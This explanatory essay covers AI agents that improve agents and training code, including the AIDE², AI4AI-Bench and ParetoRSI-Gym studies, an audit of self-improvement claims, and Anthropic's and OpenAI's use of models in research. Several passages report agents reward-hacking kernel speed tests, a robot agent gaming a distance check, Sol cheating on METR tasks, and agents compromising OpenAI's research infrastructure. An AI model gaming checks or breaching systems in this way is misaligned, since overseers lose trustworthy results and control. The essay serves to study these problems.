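The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on July 14, 2026, and called it the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² rewrites an agent's harness and does not change the model. The agent's job is to improve other code, such as a program that trains a small model or searches for a good delivery route.

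AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits the code for a task and sees a public score after each attempt. When it has spent a fixed amount of money, it submits one solution, which another program scores on private data. The grade of agent *a* is the average over T tasks:

g(*a*) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where each r is a private score. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the first agent's code. AIDE² keeps the new version if its grade is the highest so far.

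The fixed budget covers both the model's output and running the agent's solutions, so an agent can't get a better grade just by using more resources. This removes one doubt about the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. The private scores are also harder to exploit because the inner agent can't see them.

The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an existing Weco agent. Over eight days, AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years.

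The production agent also wrote all the proposals in this run. It used Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the research agents' Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's prior knowledge of agent design. The improver stayed the same throughout, so the eight-day run was ordinary self-improvement under Liu and colleagues' definition. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

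### What changed in the agent

AIDE₀ always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts came from one early draft. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, instead divides its attempts among five strategies, including cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually chooses among them using an exploration bonus of the kind Sutton and Barto describe, which favours strategies it has tried less often. Every five steps, it takes the best solution so far and continues it with a different strategy.

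AIDE₀ includes its whole history in every prompt for a new or improved solution. AIDE₈₅ includes a short summary instead, and adds up to three recent error messages only if at least 15% of its attempts have failed. Its prompts are about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Since the budget is fixed, shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts.

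These changes look like a good combination of known methods, since exploration bonuses and summaries are both standard. Not all of the new code is useful. AIDE₈₅ has a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on completed runs. They don't know which of the other changes caused the improvement.

AIDE₈₅ also repaired a scoring program that marked every test case as failed when only one had crashed. The repair was helpful, but it may account for some of the rise in the grade. An agent that can repair its scoring program might also be able to weaken it, so a record of such changes matters here too.

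### How much of the gain could be luck

Each grade contains some random error, and a loop that keeps the highest grade will tend to keep lucky versions. Chen and colleagues work out what would happen if none of the proposals were any better than the original. Suppose the grades differ only by independent random errors. The second grade then has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

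1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two further runs. These counts are too close to 4.2 to show much by themselves. The comparison is rough because some proposals did not run and so received no grade, and because real errors may not be independent.

The size of the gain is more informative than the number of accepted changes, but luck can also inflate it. If errors are normally distributed, the best of 100 equally good agents would score on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the first. Luck alone could therefore produce a rise of 0.075 if the standard deviation of each grade were about 0.03. AIDE² averaged several runs of each task to reduce the error, but tests not used to select agents provide better evidence.

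Srikanth and colleagues ran four such tests, covering programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and the improvement of a physics-based weather model. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the production agent on all four. AIDE₄₇, an earlier version from the same run, beat AIDE₈₅ on two, so the later changes did not help everywhere.

None of the tasks used for selection resembled the weather test. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same type of improvement in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the production agent found a comparable one at most once. This was only one task, but the result suggests that the new agents found good solutions more reliably.

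Reward hacking also became less common. The researchers asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, then checked how much of the measured gain remained when the kernels were part of a real training program. AIDE₀ exploited the isolated speed test in 21 of 38 cases (55%), AIDE₄₇ in 15 (39%) and AIDE₈₅ in 12 (32%). The production agent did so in 15. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging, but AIDE₈₅ did better than the production agent by only three cases.

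### The ignition test

For self-improvement to become recursive, the new agents also have to be better at rewriting agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having AIDE₄₇ run the outer loop and rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. In a second set of runs, the production agent rewrote another copy of AIDE₄₇, also for 50 steps. They call this comparison the "ignition test".

The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇ approached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, so AIDE₄₇ may have worked faster. But there were only three runs with each improver, and the results varied too much to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

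However, the production agent is a demanding standard. AIDE² never had AIDE₀ run the outer loop in this test, so AIDE₄₇ could be a much better improver than the agent it started from and still only match the production agent. Testing AIDE₀ alongside the production agent would show whether the self-improvement run had made the improver better, as well as whether the new improver was better than the production agent people had built.

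### Agents that change how models learn

A better harness helps the agent that uses it, but a better training algorithm could help every model people train afterwards. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can design such an algorithm. They collected the code of ten research projects, each of which produces a model in a different way, such as supervised training, RL for agents, or pruning (removing some of a network's weights).

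An agent had four hours and one graphics chip to improve each algorithm, and it could run quick tests during that time. The researchers kept only its code, ran it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scored the resulting model on a test the agent had never had access to. They gave the original code the same time and hardware.

To compare the ten tasks, Chi and colleagues put the results on a common scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above 0.1, the score is

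0.1 + 0.9 · (new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

For example, the original pruning algorithm produced a language model with a perplexity of 53.4, where lower is better and 1 is perfect. The scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, which is 3.98 for the original and 0 for a perfect model. One agent reduced the perplexity to 16.2, whose logarithm is 2.79. That is 30% of the way from the original to a perfect model (1.19/3.98), so the agent's score was 0.37.

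Six systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the result worse than the original or produced no usable model.

These scores are modest, but the scale makes them look lower because a score of 1 is out of reach on some tasks. For example, no model can predict ordinary text perfectly. Agents often failed to improve on existing algorithms, but Chi and colleagues didn't ask human experts to try the tasks in four hours, so the benchmark doesn't show whether people would have done better.

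### What the agents changed

Chi and colleagues used a language model to sort the changes. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 kept the same learning procedure but changed how long training ran, adjusted settings such as the learning rate, chose a different saved version of the model or changed how many weights to train. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss function, update rule or source of supervision.

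The 122 submissions that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. Much of this gap came from one task, in which some agents got perfect scores. Without that task, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems also changed the learning procedure more often, so their general ability may explain part of the remaining gap.

At the lowest reasoning-effort setting, 8% of the agents' submissions changed the learning procedure, compared with 64% at the highest. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. This suggests that some agents could work on the algorithm but tended to choose easier changes at lower effort.

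The perfect scores came on a task that originally used RL to train a model to solve puzzles over several moves. A model trained that way solved 17% of the test puzzles. The successful agents replaced RL with imitation learning. They generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves. This method only works if a program can already find the best moves.

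Another agent reduced the pruned model's perplexity to about 13 by adding two rounds of distillation after pruning, an established method that trains a smaller model to match the original. On a task that combined 72 image models, an agent first cut the time needed to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. It could then compare several ways to combine the models and choose one that worked better than a simple average.

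In these three examples, the agents did more than adjust settings, and they built useful tools before choosing a method, but the methods were mostly known. The results are better evidence that agents can do skilled research engineering than that they can invent new kinds of learning algorithm.

### Simpler search and larger search

If an agent only adjusts settings, an older search method may work better. Chi and colleagues cite a study of *autoresearch*, in which an agent edits a training script and tests each version for five minutes. The agent could change the network design and the optimiser, but its edits behaved much like a search over settings. It did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two standard methods that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings.

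That comparison is useful for checking claims about AI research agents, because an agent's explanation for a change can make ordinary trial and error look like insight. It is less informative about tasks where the best change is new code. People have to specify what CMA-ES and TPE can vary, so these methods could not have replaced RL with imitation learning.

Language models have written new training methods in some earlier work. In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners ran a loop that produced DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training models on people's preferences. Sakana AI describes it as state of the art and says a language model discovered and wrote it. The learning rule was new code, but people had defined the problem and how to score each candidate.

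A larger search may find better algorithms even if each proposal is fairly ordinary. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) argues that AI can search more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could by hand. One part of the system proposes research ideas, and another implements and runs them. The larger search is a practical advantage, especially where experiments take little compute. But trying more configurations of known methods is different from finding a new kind of method. DiscoRL had to search for a rule encoded in a neural network to get predictions that nobody had specified.

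### Why the swap test needs the same starting point

None of these tests of training code measures whether the agent became better at finding the next improvement. Measuring that requires a swap test, which compares an earlier improver with a later one on tasks that neither has used.

An ordinary run can't answer the question because the system and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. A is hard to improve and B is easy, whichever improver does the work:

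| Starting system | Gain with earlier improver | Gain with later improver |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose the earlier improver works on A and gains 0.1, while the later one works on B and gains 0.8. The later improver looks eight times as good. A swap test, which uses both improvers on A or both on B, would show no difference between them.

The same problem can hide a real improvement. As a system gets better, its remaining mistakes may become harder to fix, so a later improver may achieve smaller gains even if it is more skilled. Running the loop for longer doesn't solve this, because each improver still starts from a different system.

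The Darwin Gödel Machine comparison was between a loop whose improver could change and one whose improver could not. The agents in the two loops diverged, so this differed from a swap test. The ignition test was closer to the ideal because both improvers began with AIDE₄₇, but it used only the grades from the original tasks.

### What the audit found

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues examined how often researchers run tests like these. They searched for papers that mention recursive self-improvement and found 90 that apply the term to their own system and report an experiment. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results with a separate test.

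The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and a human reader independently classified a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader nearly always sided with the human. For the 22 papers in this sample that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, the figures were 45% and 14%.

Nearly all of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver reported some kind of comparison, but only four ran a swap test on equal budgets. The audit gives their results:

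| System | What the test compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | An original and a self-improved program for improving code | Mixed |
| MetaRSI | An original and an updated improver | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Sivia | An initial and a learned way to update an agent's skill | Later one better |
| MASS | Two generations of a model that improves workflows | Later one better |

STOP's self-improved program helped with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or the open-weight model Mixtral, so a better improver may still depend on the ability of the model that runs it. MetaRSI shows the clearest gain, with its updated improver adding about 50% more than the original did.

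The evidence from MASS is weaker because the same model acted as the agent, the judge and the improver. Another model generated the practice tasks and served as one of two outside judges. The judges' scores rose, but results on two benchmarks with automatic tests stayed flat.

These four studies show that a system can sometimes produce a better improver. But an intelligence explosion would require a growing advantage over many rounds, and three of the four studies compare only a single earlier improver with a single later one. Positive results may also be easier to publish, and 22 of the 23 comparisons in the audit favoured the proposed system.

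### When a rising score does not carry over

The audit also describes loops that looked successful by their own measures but did less well elsewhere. In one robotics project, the agent had to pass several checks before the loop accepted a change. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the target task. One check tested whether the robot's hand had come within a certain distance of an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary. People also had to repair the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

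Another project, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its coding agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search. On two benchmarks that the search had not used, the score rose by 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points, which is useful but much less than the 42.4-point gain on the original tasks. Sakana AI describes similar problems in its own work, including changes that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

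Loops that change a model's weights can have this problem too. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data for small language models over five rounds, using the results of each round to guide the next. The models learned by imitation, not RL. The researchers tested mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming, and kept a set of questions that the agents never saw.

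The best agent improved the models by an average of 2.3 points on the separate questions. Of the other two agents, one raised scores by an average of 0.6 points and the other lowered them by 0.3. These figures come from the round with the best average score on the questions the agents could see, which was the last round in only two of the nine combinations of agent and model. Improving a model in one subject could also make it worse in another. With the best agent, Qwen3-4B's programming score rose from 65.0% to 70.5% by the end, while its mathematics score fell from 65.3% to 58.7%.

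Gains also shrank in one of the audit's examples, a system that learns to interpret electrical signals from the heart. Its average gain on outside benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The improver may have run out of useful changes to try, or only harder mistakes may have remained. A swap test would help distinguish these explanations by giving the third-round improver the original system and comparing its gain with the first improver's 13.07 points.

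## AI laboratories using models to build models

Leading AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026, some of them very large. But most of the figures measure how much work the models do, and a company can give its models a great deal of work without finishing its next model much sooner.

### Code at Anthropic

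Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits.

The 80% covers only code merged for production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed news reports from late 2025 that AI already wrote 90% of the company's code. Neither percentage shows who decided what the code should do.

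Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March it surveyed 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

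Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone that much time for the job, so the fixes, though useful, didn't bring the next model four years closer.

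Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. If a task takes up a share *p* of the working time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and is now eight times as fast, the whole job is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

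### From running experiments to choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

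This is a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. The result depends on how much the original program could be improved. When AlphaEvolve worked on code that Google's experts had already tuned, it saved 1% of Gemini's training time.

In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computation.

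The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The comparison also did not match budgets, since two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about a tenth as many hours as the agents. Anthropic found that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, which is a serious limitation if small experiments are meant to replace large ones.

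Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. It selected 129 moments from real work sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and showed the models only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestions. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64%.

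These figures overstate how well the models would do in an ordinary session, because every case began with a human mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat that choice only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models faced the same cases.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced an "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the underlying tests use real AI research tasks such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up kernels, improving training recipes and improving another model. The launch results cover four separate tests and the index. GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of the new models, and Terra is a cheaper one.

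| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), OpenAI has not published the index's full tasks, their weights or the formula. The index is not a simple average of the four tests, which would be about 47% for Sol and 30% for GPT-5.5. Sol's score of 57.9% does not mean that it can do that share of AI research, or that it is that far towards recursive self-improvement.

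The separate results are more useful. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on all four, but Terra beat Sol on two. If PostTrainBench Lite gives each model the same starting point and budget, comparing GPT-5.5 with Sol on it is close to a swap test, and Sol, the newer model, did better. But people largely directed the development of GPT-5.6, so this would not show that GPT-5.5 had produced a better improver on its own.

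OpenAI also had Sol post-train Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The Decoder reports that the instructions were fairly underspecified, though they covered the training settings, the choice of chips and how to check the run. An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might once have done this work. This is a good example of a model doing most of the work of training another, but Luna is smaller than Sol and is not a better successor to it.

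OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch announcement, does not include the index in its results tables, so nobody can use it to track progress from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. OpenAI's risk categories provide a rougher measure. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework set the "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer, and the "Critical" threshold at fully automated AI research or a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024.

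In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High, according to the company's assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This rating is stronger evidence of useful research ability than a rise in an index with an unknown formula, but it is still OpenAI's judgement of its own model.

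### The automated research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

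By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or finish in one hour what would take a person two days.

The agents also need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

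Agents use a lot of computing power. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. At least some of this computing power could have run experiments instead, so a full account of the gain should subtract its cost.

Google has been less specific. The Decoder reports that co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo to turn the company's models into "primary developers" of code, and described better coding as a step towards AI that can improve itself. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* quotes Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, as calling the industry's spending a bet on recursive self-improvement. These statements describe the company's goals without measuring its progress towards them.

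### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose which figures to publish, so outside tests are valuable. Before GPT-5.6 came out, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks Sol can complete, measured by how long they take people. Sol cheated in some attempts. Excluding those attempts, METR's estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this a reliable measurement. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend.

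*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on deciding what experiments to run, a skill that Anthropic had described in June as a remaining human advantage. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming to separate the choice of experiments from the ability to write code.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. At that rate, it could achieve with about 43 hours of chip time what the best expert attempt achieved with 100. They found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are strong evidence that models can choose experiments well, at least once somebody has defined the question.

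Models did less well when the research group Epoch AI gave them tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

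On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference would be a particular problem for self-improvement, because a model might keep its own proposal over a better one.

The two studies are compatible, because a model may be excellent at choosing the next experiment for a given question but still worse than a good employee at deciding what matters and presenting a complete piece of work. The low scores on AI4AI-Bench also suggest this, since agents there often adjusted settings when they could have changed the learning algorithm.

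### When gains compound

A better model can speed up the research that leads to the next one. Whether these gains grow or fade over successive models depends on how much additional progress each gain produces.

Suppose that AI does all the research. If a company doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that each doubling of research effort leads to *r* further doublings of efficiency. If *r* is 0.7, the first doubling leads to another 0.7 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.49, and so on:

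1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3

The doublings total 3.3, which makes the software about ten times as efficient by the time the effect fades. A first gain of 1%, the size of AlphaEvolve's saving, would grow to only about 3%. But if *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and the process accelerates until something else limits it.

Researchers who estimate *r* usually count all the research done so far, not just the current effort. On that definition, if *r* is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

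| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would take about nine times as long as the first. That is impossible in practice, so the model has to break down at some point, but many doublings could happen before it does.

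*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes values at which progress would fade and values at which it would accelerate, so these estimates can't settle which would happen.

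### What could slow the process

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers L and the computing power for experiments K, so that it equals √(L × K). Doubling L alone then multiplies effort by only √2, which is half a doubling, so an *r* of 1.2 has the same effect as an *r* of 0.6. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as other limits disappear.

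More efficient software partly makes up for this, because it also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. It helps less if experiments have to be as large as the latest models to be informative. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed data from four AI companies and found that researchers could largely replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that took account of how large the leading models had become. *TasteVal* gives some reason for optimism about this limit, because a model that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

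Ideas may also become harder to find. Estimates of *r* already include this effect at its past strength, but *r* could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

Evaluation also takes time, because nobody can tell how good a large model is until it has trained for long enough, no matter how many AI researchers are available. Safety problems can add delays. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on and paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

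In August, new security rules for GPT-6 Astra cut the computing power used for RL experiments with models of its class by 59.2% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Restrictions on one model may therefore redirect research without slowing it much overall.

### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

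The researcher Ege Erdil, who worked on the Stockfish estimate, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Erdil gave reasons for a long forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). One was that AI progress depends on computing power and experiments as well as research effort, so having many AI researchers would not be enough. Another was that models lacked many of the abilities that whole jobs require. The second reason is weaker now that models can finish tasks that take people days, but the first still applies.

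Mathematics is a good guide to parts of AI research where a computer can check results quickly, such as the search for faster kernels or better ways to train small models. A system can make thousands of attempts at these and learn from each one, as it can with formal proofs. The comparison is weaker for changes that only help very large models. Testing one may take weeks on thousands of chips, so a company can make far fewer attempts.

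Anthropic argues that AI research needs few brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That supports Patel, since models are already good at this kind of work. But scaling up is the part that needs the most computing power, so if Anthropic is right, Erdil's objection about scarce computation also matters more.
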